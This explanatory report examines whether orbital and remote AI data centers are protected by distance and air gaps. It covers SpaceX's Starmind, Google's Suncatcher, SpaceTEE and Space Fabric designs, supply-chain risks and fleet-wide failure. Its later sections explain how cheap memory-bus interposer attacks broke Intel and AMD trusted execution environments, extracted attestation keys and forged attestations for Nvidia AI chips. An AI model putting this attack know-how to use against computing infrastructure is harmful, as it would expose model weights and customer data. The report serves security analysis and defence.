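# Remote location and air gaps as protection for orbital and other remote AI infrastructure

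## The machines and the assumption that protects them

An orbital data center is one or more satellites whose main purpose is computing, such as running AI models, for users elsewhere. Companies and laboratories in the United States and China have been flying small ones since 2025. The main attraction is energy, because a solar panel in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and a satellite needs no grid connection. Some of the companies also present the location as a security measure. A computer several hundred kilometers up, moving at more than seven kilometers a second, is out of reach of burglars and dishonest staff.

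Armies and power companies have long trusted computers that sit behind fences, have no internet connection, or use chips designed to resist tampering. How well these protections work depends on the attacker. The difficult case is a capable adversary, meaning an attacker with the money, skill and patience of a leading state, or one with comparable ability gained from AI.

### What is in orbit in December 2026

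The American hardware in orbit is still small. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100, a type of processor used in AI data centers on the ground. The next satellite, due in January 2027, should have about a hundred times the power, according to *Nvidia вложилась в Starcloud* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

Google launched the prototype satellite for its Project Suncatcher on October 1, 2026. It carries four Tensor Processing Units (TPUs, Google's own AI chips), but its solar panels supply only about a kilowatt, enough to run one chip at a time for roughly 20 minutes. In late October, the team sent a prompt to the satellite as it passed a ground station. Gemma 4, an open model from Google DeepMind, replied with a haiku, which the satellite sent down over the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard (The Vanguard USA,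 2026).

China has more machines in orbit. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, launched the first twelve satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. Nine months later, the constellation had ten AI models on board and the lab had linked six of the satellites to one another, according to Xinhua's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026). TRT World's *China's three-body solution* puts the speed of these laser links at up to 100 gigabits a second. ADA Space, a partner in that project, launched eight more computing satellites on October 14, 2026, as part of its own program, which it plans to expand to 2,800 satellites. The company has since trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on one of the eight (Adaspace, 2026).

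On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of radio spectrum, licensed SpaceX's Starmind constellation of orbital data centers for up to one million satellites, at altitudes from 500 to about 1,002 kilometers. SpaceX's Starlink internet network has just over 11,000. The first Starmind satellite has to be working by November 2033 and the last by November 2040, Voice&Data (2026) reported. None has flown, but Elon Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites*. Each satellite would span 70 to 75 meters and generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

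Orbit is an extreme case of a remote site. On Earth, operators have put data centers in deserts, in the far north of Scandinavia and in disused mines, and Microsoft once ran one in a sealed steel cylinder on the seabed off Scotland. Operators usually chose these sites for cheap power or cooling, with security as an extra selling point. People can reach all of these places with ordinary equipment. Weapons can reach them too, and strikes have already hit data centers in the Gulf.

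### What there is to protect

The most valuable thing on an AI computer is often the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file has the model. The computer also holds cryptographic keys, secret numbers that unlock its data and prove its identity. Confidentiality means that outsiders can't get the weights or keys. Integrity means that nobody has altered the software, the weights or the answers, so users get correct results. Availability means that the service works when users need it.

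Distance does not protect confidentiality, integrity and availability equally. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of costs and risks by the research group Forethought, concludes that data in orbit would be substantially harder to steal but that the machines would be easier to destroy, since anyone can see where a satellite is and several states have weapons that can hit one. Integrity is also at risk in orbit because radiation flips bits in memory, sometimes without setting off the usual monitoring tools. The study cites a Google measurement of roughly one uncorrectable error per ten million inferences (an inference is one run of a model to produce an answer), a rate that hardly matters for most uses. But an operator who expects stray errors might mistake a deliberate change for one caused by radiation.

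The demonstrations so far have posed little risk to confidentiality. Anyone can download Gemma 4 or Qwen3-32B, so a thief who copied either from a satellite would have gained nothing. The theft of an unreleased frontier model would matter more because its weights are not public.

### Gaps, locks and links

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a protected computer and outside networks. Staff move data across it by carrying a disk or a USB stick. Physical access means being able to touch, open, probe, alter or remove the hardware itself. People confuse being air-gapped with being physically out of reach, but a computer can be either without being the other. A cleaner can touch an air-gapped computer in an office, while a satellite is out of reach but must always be on some network to be useful.

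Companies that cannot keep strangers away from their hardware, for instance because they rent it in somebody else's building, can use a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is a part of a processor meant to keep anyone, even the machine's operator, from reading or altering the code and data inside it. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement about which software it is running, and a remote customer checks the signature before sending weights or keys. This process relies on the root of trust, the key or component on which every later security check depends. Someone who extracts the signing key can issue valid-looking attestations for a machine running any software.

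Operators send a satellite orders and receive its status over the command link, a radio or laser connection. The ground segment consists of the antennas, control centers and networks on Earth that operate the satellite. An attacker who takes over the ground segment may be able to send orders over the command link as the owner would, without physically reaching the satellite.

### When people can touch a satellite

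A satellite is out of physical reach only after launch. Before that, people design its chips, often with software and circuit blocks from outside firms, manufacture and package them, assemble them onto boards and write the firmware (the low-level software that starts the hardware up). At each step, people have access to the product or its blueprints. SpaceX wants to do more of this work itself and is building a satellite factory in Bastrop, Texas, and planning a chip plant with Tesla. But Mint's *Explained* also describes a modular design that accepts AI hardware from different chipmakers, and Nvidia is to supply processors.

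Google's prototype, built with the satellite company Planet Labs, illustrates the handling that follows. Engineers shook it along all three axes to imitate a launch, and tested chips of the same family in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The Free Press Journal reported that the satellite then flew as one of 130 payloads on a shared SpaceX rocket. Google had installed Gemma 4 before launch, according to Business Today's *Google's AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip*, so the weights were aboard while people could still reach the machine.

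Forethought suggests avoiding this by launching the satellite "empty" and sending the weights up over an encrypted link once it is in orbit. The people who built and launched it would then never have had physical access to the model, but they would have had access to the hardware that later receives it. The encryption protects the upload only if the right satellite, and nobody else, holds the key, which depends on a root of trust made on the ground.

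Physical access to Google's satellite ended when the rocket released it about an hour after liftoff, but the team could still control it by radio and spent about three weeks switching on and testing its computers. Most designs assume that nobody will ever visit, so no technician could replace a broken chip or inspect a suspicious one. Forethought estimates that about 9 percent of the chips would fail permanently each year, a loss of about 38 percent over a five-year life.

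In a letter to the FCC in May, SpaceX (2026) committed to disposing of all retired satellites below 600 kilometers by controlled re-entry, which burns them up. For higher satellites, it asked for the option of using disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, a request the FCC has deferred. The choice affects security because re-entry destroys the memory chips and any data on them, while a retired satellite in a disposal orbit still has its chips and may have nobody monitoring it.

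### Four claims in one

Companies that sell orbital computing advertise its isolation as a security feature. Axiom Space, an American company developing a private space station, has had two data center nodes in orbit since January 11, 2026. Its sales page for the service, *Orbital Data Centers*, offers "physically isolated infrastructure" under the heading "Unmatched Security". The company adds end-to-end encryption and a "zero-trust architecture", a design that checks authorization for every request, wherever it comes from. Both are sensible, but a machine that nobody could send requests to would not need them. The page also advertises over-the-air software updates, laser links to other spacecraft, commercial off-the-shelf hardware, and upgrades by resupply mission or by swapping out modules. The resupply missions would restore some of the physical access that isolation is supposed to remove.

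Lonestar, a startup that set out to store customers' data on the Moon, relied on distance more directly. Its chief executive, Chris Stott, told Reuters that the Moon is "far enough that we can have security on (communications)", as quoted in Space Insider's *Lonestar Plans to Build The Lone Data Center on The Moon*. Distance alone seems unlikely to provide that security. The radio beam from a small antenna on the Moon covers the whole side of the Earth facing the Moon, so anyone there with a good enough dish can pick it up, and encryption has to keep the contents private. Lonestar also planned to back up its lunar operations at a data center in Tampa, Florida, which would be an easier target for a thief if it held the same files.

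Forethought, which has nothing to sell, makes a more careful version of the argument. It says that orbit removes physical access and insiders "almost entirely", with "no humans on site, no USB ports, no maintenance visits", but names the ground segment and the pre-launch supply chain as the weak points. Two research designs, SpaceTEE and Space Fabric, go further and base a trusted computer's security on the assumption that nobody can physically reach it.

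Behind phrases like "physically isolated" there are at least four separate claims, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing:

1. Nobody can reach the machine. In orbit this means that no person or robot can get close enough to touch or probe it between launch and disposal, or at least not without the owner noticing.
2. No network path leads to it. This is the air gap proper, and it covers the owner's own command link as well as customers' traffic.
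3. It was clean when its makers sealed it. A supply-chain attack, which compromises a product through its makers, parts, updates or delivery, would make this false before the rocket leaves the ground.
4. Its hardware resists whoever does reach it. The strong form is tamper-proof, meaning that interference cannot succeed. Tamper-evident hardware promises only that the owner can notice the interference afterwards.

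Remoteness and tamper resistance can substitute for each other against an attacker who needs physical access. Weak hardware does no harm while nobody can reach it, and an attacker who reaches a chip gains little if he cannot open it. An intruder on the network does not need physical access, and a hardware implant (a component or circuit change secretly added to make equipment spy, fail or obey an outsider) is inside the machine from the start. An implant's usefulness also depends on the machine's network connections. In a truly air-gapped machine, an implant needs a covert channel, which carries data through something never meant to carry it, such as heat, sound or radio noise. On a satellite, it may be able to use the transmitter.

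### Starmind has no air gap

Starmind's license and filings are enough to settle the claim about networks, because they show a network path from the public internet to its computers. The satellites will communicate mainly by laser, with each other and with Starlink satellites. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX as saying that the Starlink network "will transmit traffic to authorized earth stations on the ground". A question typed on a phone would therefore travel over the internet to an earth station, up to a Starlink satellite and across by laser to a Starmind computer, and the answer would return through the same network. Encryption and strict separation between customers may guard that path well, but any cloud provider on the ground has the same defenses.

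Orders to the satellites would normally go by laser too, since SpaceX asked for radio only as a backup. The backup would use the Ka-band, a range of microwave frequencies common in satellite internet, with 28.6 to 29.1 gigahertz for signals going up and 18.8 to 19.3 gigahertz for signals coming down. SpaceX called these links "cold backup only" and said no satellites would normally transmit on them. The satellites would still carry the radio, however. One that has lost its lasers must either switch the radio on by itself or already have its receiver on, and the letter does not explain which.

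SpaceX told the FCC that it might also use the backup radio to send down AI results for customers before disposing of a failing satellite. In the *Waiver Requests* filed with its application, it noted that every beam listed for commands may also carry other backup traffic. So the emergency control hardware is connected in some way to the hardware that holds customers' data, and software has to keep the two apart.

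Suncatcher's prototype has contact only when it passes a ground station, and the team times its computing sessions to fit. An attacker therefore has less time to work in, but could still use the wireless link during those passes. Commands can also go from satellite to ground. In April 2026 ADA Space announced that AI models aboard its satellites had remotely controlled software agents on the ground, according to Global Times' *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network*. Whoever controlled such a satellite might gain a way into the systems on Earth that take its instructions.

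## The argument that distance can replace tamper-proof hardware

Tamper-proof hardware is difficult to make because an attacker who gets hold of it can take it to a laboratory and keep trying. The attacker can open the case, record traffic on the memory bus (the wiring between processor and memory), or measure small changes in power use that depend on the secret key. Researchers have defeated current TEEs with devices inserted on the memory bus. All of these attacks need somebody near the machine. If nobody can get near it, the argument goes, ordinary chips will protect a secret as well as hardened ones. To reach a machine in orbit, an attacker would need a space mission, which few states could carry out and other states would probably notice.

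Michalevsky and Winetraub (2017) turned this argument into a design in *SpaceTEE*. They started from hardware security modules, sealed devices that create and sign with cryptographic keys without releasing them. Only 13 of the 332 modules on a US government list of validated products met the highest standard of physical security. The two Stanford researchers instead proposed putting a module in a CubeSat, a satellite ten centimeters on each side that weighs less than 1.33 kilograms.

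### A signing key made in orbit

The proposed module, SpaceHSM, would serve as a certificate authority, which signs the digital certificates that web browsers use to check whether a site is genuine. Anyone who steals the authority's private key can impersonate any site.

In the threat model, the attacker can occasionally take over all the computers and buildings on Earth that serve the system. He can also read the satellite's code and data before launch, and use the command link for a while to request forged certificates. But he can't touch the satellite, and he can't imitate its broadcasts for long in many places at once. Michalevsky and Winetraub also assume that the software is secure and that the satellite lacks a command, found on many others, that sends its entire memory to the ground.

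The system then works in four steps:

1. After launch, the satellite generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it broadcasts. Someone who copied its memory on the ground gained nothing, since the private key did not exist yet.
2. Ground stations in different places compare the public keys they receive. Once enough of them agree, the system goes into service.
3. A ground station sends up a certificate. The satellite signs it and updates an accumulator, a short number computed from every certificate it has signed so far, which it broadcasts continuously.
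4. The ground station enters the signed certificate in a public log that people can add to but not delete from. Anyone can compute the accumulator from the log and compare it with the satellite's.

If an attacker gets a forged certificate signed and keeps it out of the log, the two numbers no longer match, and anyone watching can tell that an entry is missing. If the attacker logs it, the owner of the impersonated site can find it there. The satellite still signs the forgery, so the log exposes misuse of the key but doesn't prevent it.

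A mismatch also disrupts the service, so an attacker could cause an disruption just by sending requests. To recover, the satellite switches to a new secret key for its command link, derived from a random seed that engineers installed before launch. The operator keeps a copy of the seed offline on Earth. This version of the design therefore needs the stricter assumption that no attacker had access to the satellite before launch.

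### Destroying, approaching and altering a satellite

Michalevsky and Winetraub argue that anti-satellite weapons could destroy a satellite but could not bring it back for examination. Destroying SpaceHSM would stop it from signing anything new, but the private key would be lost rather than revealed, and people could still verify the old certificates. The same reasoning applies to any secret held in orbit, as long as nobody can capture a satellite intact. The owner would still need a replacement, and a backup copy of the secret on Earth would be an easier target for thieves.

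The authors expected physical access to become easier as spaceflight got cheaper, so they proposed watching for approaching objects. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) tracks objects as small as a baseball and publishes their orbits. The operator would check this catalog daily, and if something came close, everyone would stop trusting that satellite's key. The authors also considered a remote attack in which a laser heats the satellite to cause calculation errors. A faulty signature can help an attacker work out the private key, so the satellite would check each signature before sending it.

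One proposed check for tampering before launch uses the satellite's spin. Engineers would wrap the computer in Kapton tape, a heat-resistant film, and measure the satellite's moment of inertia. This is how strongly an object resists changes in its rotation, and it depends on how the object's mass is distributed around the axis. In orbit, the operator would estimate it again from changes in the rotation rate, using the satellite's radio signal or images of it. A different result would mean that somebody had added, removed or moved something.

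Michalevsky and Winetraub left the precision of this check to further study, but the check seems far too coarse to detect an added chip. *Towards Active Excitation-Based Dynamic Inertia Identification in Satellites* (2025) reports average errors of 1.4 to 11 percent in simulated estimates of a CubeSat's inertia, depending on the method and the maneuver. A solid cube of a CubeSat's size and weight has a moment of inertia of about 0.0022 kg·m². Adding a one-gram chip five centimeters from the axis would raise that by about 0.1 percent, and altering software would not change it at all. Michalevsky and Winetraub also expected launch vibration to shake loose any part that an intruder had fitted badly, but an implant soldered in at the factory would hold as well as the genuine chips.

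Michalevsky and Winetraub estimated that one module would cost about $170,000 to build and launch, or about $95,000 each if two shared a CubeSat, which is cheap for a satellite. Conventional modules of the second-highest security level cost up to $50,000 at the time.

The two researchers then founded a company, Cryptosat, to put the idea into practice. The company built its first satellite, Crypto1, from off-the-shelf parts, and it launched in May 2022, according to Protocol Labs' *Meet Cryptosat*. Crypto2 followed in January 2023 with 30 times the computing power, according to The Block's *Cryptosat launches second satellite with 30 times faster computation* (2023). The claims about physical security also became stronger. The 2017 paper had called physical access very unlikely "as of today", but Michalevsky (2023) promised "perfect physical isolation" in *Crypto-satellites*, a talk at the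 US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Crypto3, launched in November 2023, had three computer cards and two modems for Iridium, a commercial satellite network that was to carry commands and data. According to Kulu's *CRYPTO3 Spacecraft*, it re-entered the atmosphere on March 29, 2025. The three flights showed that a startup can put such a device in orbit, but they could not show how it would fare against a capable adversary.

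### Proving that a program runs in orbit

SpaceHSM performs the same single function for every user. Customers who rent computing time on someone else's satellite have a harder problem. They need to know which program is running and whether it is running on the satellite, since an identical circuit board in a laboratory could give the same answers. Rezabek, Malkhi and Yahalom (2026) try to solve this problem in *Space Fabric*. All three work for SpaceComputer, a startup developing Space Fabric as its first product, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

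Like SpaceHSM, Space Fabric makes its keys after launch. Intel and AMD build a secret into each processor at the factory, and the processor's attestations depend on it, so customers have to trust the manufacturer to guard that secret or erase its copy. Space Fabric uses two secure elements, small chips that store keys and sign with them. NXP's SE050 has a security certification but an unpublished design, while Tropic Square has published the design of its TROPIC01. Each chip generates its own keys when it first starts up in orbit, and both must sign every attestation, so a forger would have to compromise both chips.

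However, if radiation or a fault disables one chip, customers may choose to accept the other's signature alone. An attacker who could disable one chip would then need to break only the other.

To prove where the computer is, the satellite collects endorsements from ground stations. A station sends a random number, and the satellite returns it signed, along with its public keys and an attestation. If everything checks out, the station signs the public keys with a time stamp. The satellite needs

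t_GS + 2·t_ch + 1

endorsements within a set time window. Here t_GS is the number of dishonest stations the system should tolerate and t_ch is the number of radio links an attacker can hijack at once. The hijacked links count double because an attacker could use one link at the end of its hijack, switch to another, and fit both into the same window. The extra endorsement must then come from an honest station talking directly to the satellite. If both numbers are two, the satellite needs seven endorsements, which takes about 6 to 11 hours at an altitude of 500 kilometers.

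This count is correct only if each hijack occupies the attacker for the whole window, which the paper sets at 12 hours. The paper justifies the limit by the difficulty of moving directional radio equipment between distant stations during passes of five to ten minutes. That seems reasonable for an attacker who has to transport a dish. But an attacker who broke into the network equipment between a station's antenna and its signing computer could move to the next station as fast as he could log in, and might collect all seven endorsements by hijacking one link at a time.

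Rezabek and colleagues also describe four limits of the protocol. An attacker who controls the rest of the satellite can cut off its trusted computer. An attacker who controls all the radio links can give a computer on Earth a valid-looking certificate. The satellite cannot verify where a ground station is. If the satellite can pass a station's questions to a computer on Earth and relay the answers, the station cannot tell that the work happened on the ground.

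The paper's working version uses a USB Armory Mk II, a computer the size of a flash drive, and a Raspberry Pi 5 hobby computer to relay its messages. It was not tested on AI accelerators. SpaceComputer planned a first orbital test for October 2026, according to ISS Tracker's *SpaceComputer to conduct on-orbit test of secure computing infrastructure*. A dedicated CubeSat is due to fly in the last quarter of 2027, according to Metro.cz's *Brněnská Spacemanic spolupracuje na družici, která otestuje kyberbezpečnost*.

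### What the customer still has to trust

SpaceComputer's chief executive, Daniel Bar, said of Space Fabric that "there is no part in the process that needs to be trusted", as quoted in Payload's *SpaceComputer and Spacemanic Partner on Security Demo Mission*. But his colleagues' paper still requires trust, though only that the operator correctly registers the chips' serial numbers and other public identifiers before launch. The paper also relies on this registration to address the relay problem, since a computer on Earth would have the wrong chips.

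But a serial number identifies a chip, not its location. A dishonest owner could register two secure elements, keep them in a laboratory and launch a satellite that only relays messages. The registered chips would still sign every answer. The paper assumes that a relay would be too slow to fit into a pass, but a pass lasts minutes and an honest exchange takes less than a second. The customer therefore has to trust that the registered chips were launched. The paper's threat model covers this by assuming that the hardware's owner will install genuine parts and protect them until launch.

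*Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper led by Rezabek, addresses the same problem on Earth, without the help of distance. It relies on the data center's operator to keep attackers away from the machines, on the grounds that the operator would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking them itself. Space Fabric is meant to replace that commercial incentive with a physical barrier, but the barrier doesn't exist until launch. Before then, the customer depends on the owner's honesty much as he would on the ground.

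Both satellite designs also need parts that have not been tampered with. Rezabek and colleagues exclude hardware sabotage before launch from their threat model, although using two manufacturers gives some protection against it. *Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations* (2026) similarly assumes, in a footnote, that the supply chain is secure and the hardware has no backdoors. That is a fair way for a researcher to limit the problem when designing a protocol, but the supply chain may be the easiest way for a capable adversary to compromise a buyer's system.

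Software is another shared weakness. The two secure elements sign whatever Space Fabric's trusted software gives them, so a flaw in that software could make both chips sign a false statement even if an attacker has broken neither. The Space Fabric paper acknowledges that any vulnerability in this code would directly undermine the guarantees, and it recommends formal verification, a mathematical proof that code behaves as specified.

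The claim that nobody can get close to the hardware depends on who else is on board. Rezabek told Payload that a shared satellite may carry 20 to 30 different payloads and that the attacker could be in one of them. He was explaining why customers need Space Fabric, but his example also weakens the argument from distance. Michalevsky and Winetraub cite experiments that extracted secrets from computers without contact, some from up to tens of meters away. An attacker with a payload on the same satellite would be much closer and would have months to eavesdrop. Space Fabric's threat model assumes that such eavesdropping on the trusted computer does not happen.

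The prototype already relies on distance in place of some hardware protection. Its processor does not encrypt its memory, and the wires to the secure elements carry unencrypted signals. The paper states that this would be unacceptable on the ground but is defensible on a sealed satellite. Its introduction claims that orbit "eliminates the threat vector entirely", but the paper later advises treating inaccessibility as "a supplement to hardware security features, not a substitute". The later advice is more consistent with the paper's own list of exclusions.

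### From a key module to thousands of AI satellites

A signing key can be created inside a chip and never leave it, but model weights are usually trained on the ground, where the developer keeps copies, so a thief could steal them without reaching a satellite. Generating keys in orbit would still protect weights sent to satellites that were launched without them, as Forethought proposes, and customers could encrypt their prompts using the same keys. It would also still matter whether an attacker could capture a satellite or only destroy it, since destroying it would not give the attacker its weights.

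Revoking trust after a suspicious approach is less useful for an AI satellite than for one that holds signing keys. People can stop accepting a key that may have been stolen, but stolen weights remain usable, so an alarm would have to come early enough for the satellite to erase them first. A satellite at 500 kilometers circles the Earth about 15 times between two daily checks of the catalog. Rezabek and colleagues expect changes in orbit, communications or telemetry to reveal an intruder, but concede that a sophisticated adversary might stay hidden. Spacecraft have already approached other countries' satellites uninvited. In a constellation of thousands, the operator would also have to distinguish a hostile approach from many harmless ones.

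SpaceHSM's slow radio is itself a security feature. It can send only 2,400 bits a second, so sending a terabyte of model weights would take more than a century of nonstop transmission. The laser links between China's Three-Body satellites, which run at up to 100 gigabits a second, could send the same file in 80 seconds. SpaceHSM's public log would also be hard for an AI service to reproduce, because the service's answers are private, while anyone may see SpaceHSM's signatures. The AI service's operator could log each software update and each model it loads, but that log would not reveal weights hidden in ordinary traffic.

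The hardware is larger too. Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, the computer for SpaceX's Starmind satellites, on December 1, 2026. It combines 72 AI processors with 36 conventional ones and weighs about half a metric ton, according to Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026). The computer alone weighs about 375 times as much as SpaceTEE's CubeSat. Weighing or spinning hardware this heavy would not reveal a gram of extra electronics.

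An orbital AI system also could not run software as simple as the cryptographic libraries that Michalevsky and Winetraub considered, which take up between 11 and 125 kilobytes, small enough for experts to read line by line. Nvidia wants developers to use the same models, libraries and tools in orbit as on Earth, which is convenient for customers but also lets an attacker practise an attack on a similar machine in a ground laboratory. Passing attestation at the start is also not enough for a satellite's whole life. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) warns that attestation does not indicate which satellites remain trustworthy over lifetimes of 5 to 15 years, and that compromised ones may go undetected.

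### How much the last step of isolation adds

A simple calculation helps compare physical isolation with the other protections. The table gives the chance that an attacker compromises a machine at each stage without anyone noticing. The stage figures are invented.

| Stage | On Earth | In orbit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Design | 2% | 2% |
| Parts | 3% | 3% |
| Assembly | 2% | 2% |
| Delivery | 1% | 1% |
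| Command link | 5% | 5% |
| On-site access | 10% | 1% |
| **At least one compromise** | **21%** | **13%** |

The last row comes from multiplying the chances that each stage stays safe and subtracting the result from one:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₆)

On Earth this gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 21 percent. With these numbers, moving to orbit cuts the risk by more than a third, to about 13 percent. Making on-site access to the satellite impossible would only lower that to about 12 percent, while halving the risk from the command link would lower it to 11 percent. The benefit of orbit also depends on how well the site on Earth is guarded. If a well-run site had a 3 percent risk from on-site access, its total risk would be 15 percent, less than two points above the satellite's.

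The multiplication assumes that a failure at one stage doesn't change the chance of failure at the others, which may not hold against a capable adversary. If he succeeds in altering the parts, he has no reason to attack the command link as well, and if he fails, he may try harder elsewhere. Depending on how the risks overlap, the total risk for a machine in orbit could be anywhere from 5 percent, the largest single risk, to 14 percent, the sum of all six.

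For a fleet, the bigger problem is that the satellites share parts. Suppose each of 1,000 satellites has a 3 percent chance of containing a sabotaged chip. If the risks were independent, the owner should expect about 30 bad satellites and could carry on with the other 970. If all the chips came from one design with a 3 percent chance of being sabotaged, the average would still be 30, but there would be a 97 percent chance that every satellite is sound and a 3 percent chance that all 1,000 are compromised. Shared software and a shared update key create the same risk. Nvidia intends Kyber Galaxy as a reference architecture for other space companies, so even competing fleets might fail together. Small satellites already share vulnerable radios, and Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) inferred in *SatBleed* that at least 28 satellites in orbit are open to takeover through flaws in widely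 used radio modules.

Shared parts also weaken systems in which satellites verify one another. SpaceHSM satellites could confirm each other's public keys, and Space Fabric would let certified satellites endorse new ones. If ten satellites had the same sabotaged chip, all ten could endorse an eleventh, and their endorsements would provide no more assurance than one.

Buying from several manufacturers would make it less likely that the whole fleet fails at once, but it would not necessarily protect the weights. If every satellite holds the same model, a thief needs only one of them. If each of 1,000 satellites had an independent 3 percent chance of being compromised, at least one almost certainly would be.

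## Laboratory attacks on hardened hardware

SpaceTEE and Space Fabric both assume that ordinary hardware cannot protect secrets from someone with physical access to it. University researchers tested this assumption on Intel's and AMD's server TEEs in 2024 and 2025, and broke the protections of both with equipment costing between $10 and $1,000.

### How a processor hides its memory

A server's processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules, so the data crosses the memory bus whenever the processor needs it. A TEE encrypts each block of data as it leaves the processor and decrypts it on the way back. The key never leaves the processor, so someone who taps the bus sees only encrypted data, or ciphertext.

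Intel's and AMD's servers use deterministic encryption, which always turns the same input into the same output:

C = E(K, a, P)

Here P is a block of data, a is its address in memory, K is the key and C is the ciphertext. Because the address is part of the input, the same data gives different ciphertext at different addresses. But as *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains, the same data written twice to the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes.

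An eavesdropper who can't decrypt the data can therefore still see when a value repeats. If only a few values are possible, he can work out which ciphertext stands for each and compile a dictionary. An attacker who can also write to memory can carry out a replay attack, in which he puts an old ciphertext back and the processor decrypts it as though it were current.

Intel's original TEE for personal computers, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), resisted both. Its encryption changed with every write, and a tree of counters and checks let the processor detect old or altered data. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that Intel dropped the tree for servers because each extra level, while covering eight times as much memory, gives the processor more to fetch. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and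 colleagues, 2026), protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, a factor of about 2,000, which would have taken four more levels.

According to Intel's paper, server SGX gives up protection from alteration and replay by an attacker with access to the hardware. It keeps data confidential only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data, which happens constantly on the bus of a running server.

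### Attacks for ten to a thousand dollars

The forerunner, BadRAM (2024), used a memory module that misreported its size. Two addresses then mapped to the same memory cells, so an attacker could reach protected data through the address that the TEE didn't protect. According to SecurityWeek, the attack broke AMD's protections with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including a startup check for addresses that share memory cells.

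In September 2025, the same team got around the check with Battering RAM, an interposer, or small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work, says the device cost less than 50 euros. It behaves normally while the machine starts up and redirects addresses later, so the check finds nothing wrong. On Intel's machines, this let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will. Server SGX encrypts all protected programs with one key, so an attacker can replay a victim's ciphertext into their own program and have the processor decrypt it. The attack also worked on AMD's servers.

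Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap at about the same time. Its interposer only records ciphertext, which the attacker compares with a dictionary. The researchers built the device from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and used it to extract the key that signs SGX attestations in data centers, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

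Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older generation of memory. In October 2025, the WireTap team and a colleague extended the method to DDR5, which newer servers use, and named the new attack TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of eavesdropping on a memory bus at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated signal recorders. Their equipment could record only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they also needed control of the operating system to route the data they wanted to that channel. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the attack takes three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a briefcase.

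The theft of Intel's attestation key shows how much an eavesdropper can learn without decrypting anything. For each signature, the processor picks a fresh secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, and r, s and n are public. Anyone who learns k can solve the equation for d. While computing r, the processor repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, and the choice of entry depends on a few bits of k. The ciphertexts on the bus revealed which entry it had fetched. If the table had 16 entries, each lookup would give away four bits, and 64 lookups would expose a 256-bit number. The researchers needed to watch only one signature.

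Researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, on AMD's newest servers. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from other software on the machine, but the ciphertext still crosses the memory bus.

| Attack | Memory | Processors | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | under €50 | Reading and writing protected memory on Intel |
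| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | under $1,000 | Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, signing keys on AMD |

(TDX and SEV-SNP are the TEEs that Intel and AMD sell for protecting whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent.)

These experiments show that the attacks are possible and cheap, but not how often anyone carries them out. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of TEE.fail being used outside the laboratory. This is weak reassurance, because KU Leuven says an attacker can use Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

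### Forged and borrowed attestations

A forger with a stolen Intel key can pass off even a computer with another company's processor as an Intel TEE. The key in the TEE.fail experiment came from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

This also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia's Confidential Compute, available on the H100, H200, B100 and B200, issues its own attestations but does not tie them to the virtual machine using the chip. Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel attestation and used an Nvidia attestation from a different computer, so they did not need to break into an Nvidia chip or own one. They could then run two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without TEE protection while passing both checks.

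Goodin quotes Nvidia's reply that physical controls, along with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk. But the researchers had just forged TDX attestations, so mainly the physical controls are left to reduce it.

Starcloud's first satellite carries an H100, and nobody can fit an interposer to it now that it is in orbit. But an attacker may be able to deceive a customer of an orbital data center without reaching the satellite, by taking the key from a similar server in his own laboratory and presenting that server as the one in orbit. This would fool a customer who accepts any genuine Intel machine. Accepting only particular chips would be safer, because Intel's certificate ties a stolen key to the chip it came from. Secret Network, a blockchain service, took this approach after WireTap by restricting its network to a list of known machines.

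### What the vendors say they protect

Intel said that its memory encryption was not meant to stop interposer attacks and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. It kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks were out of scope for SEV-SNP.

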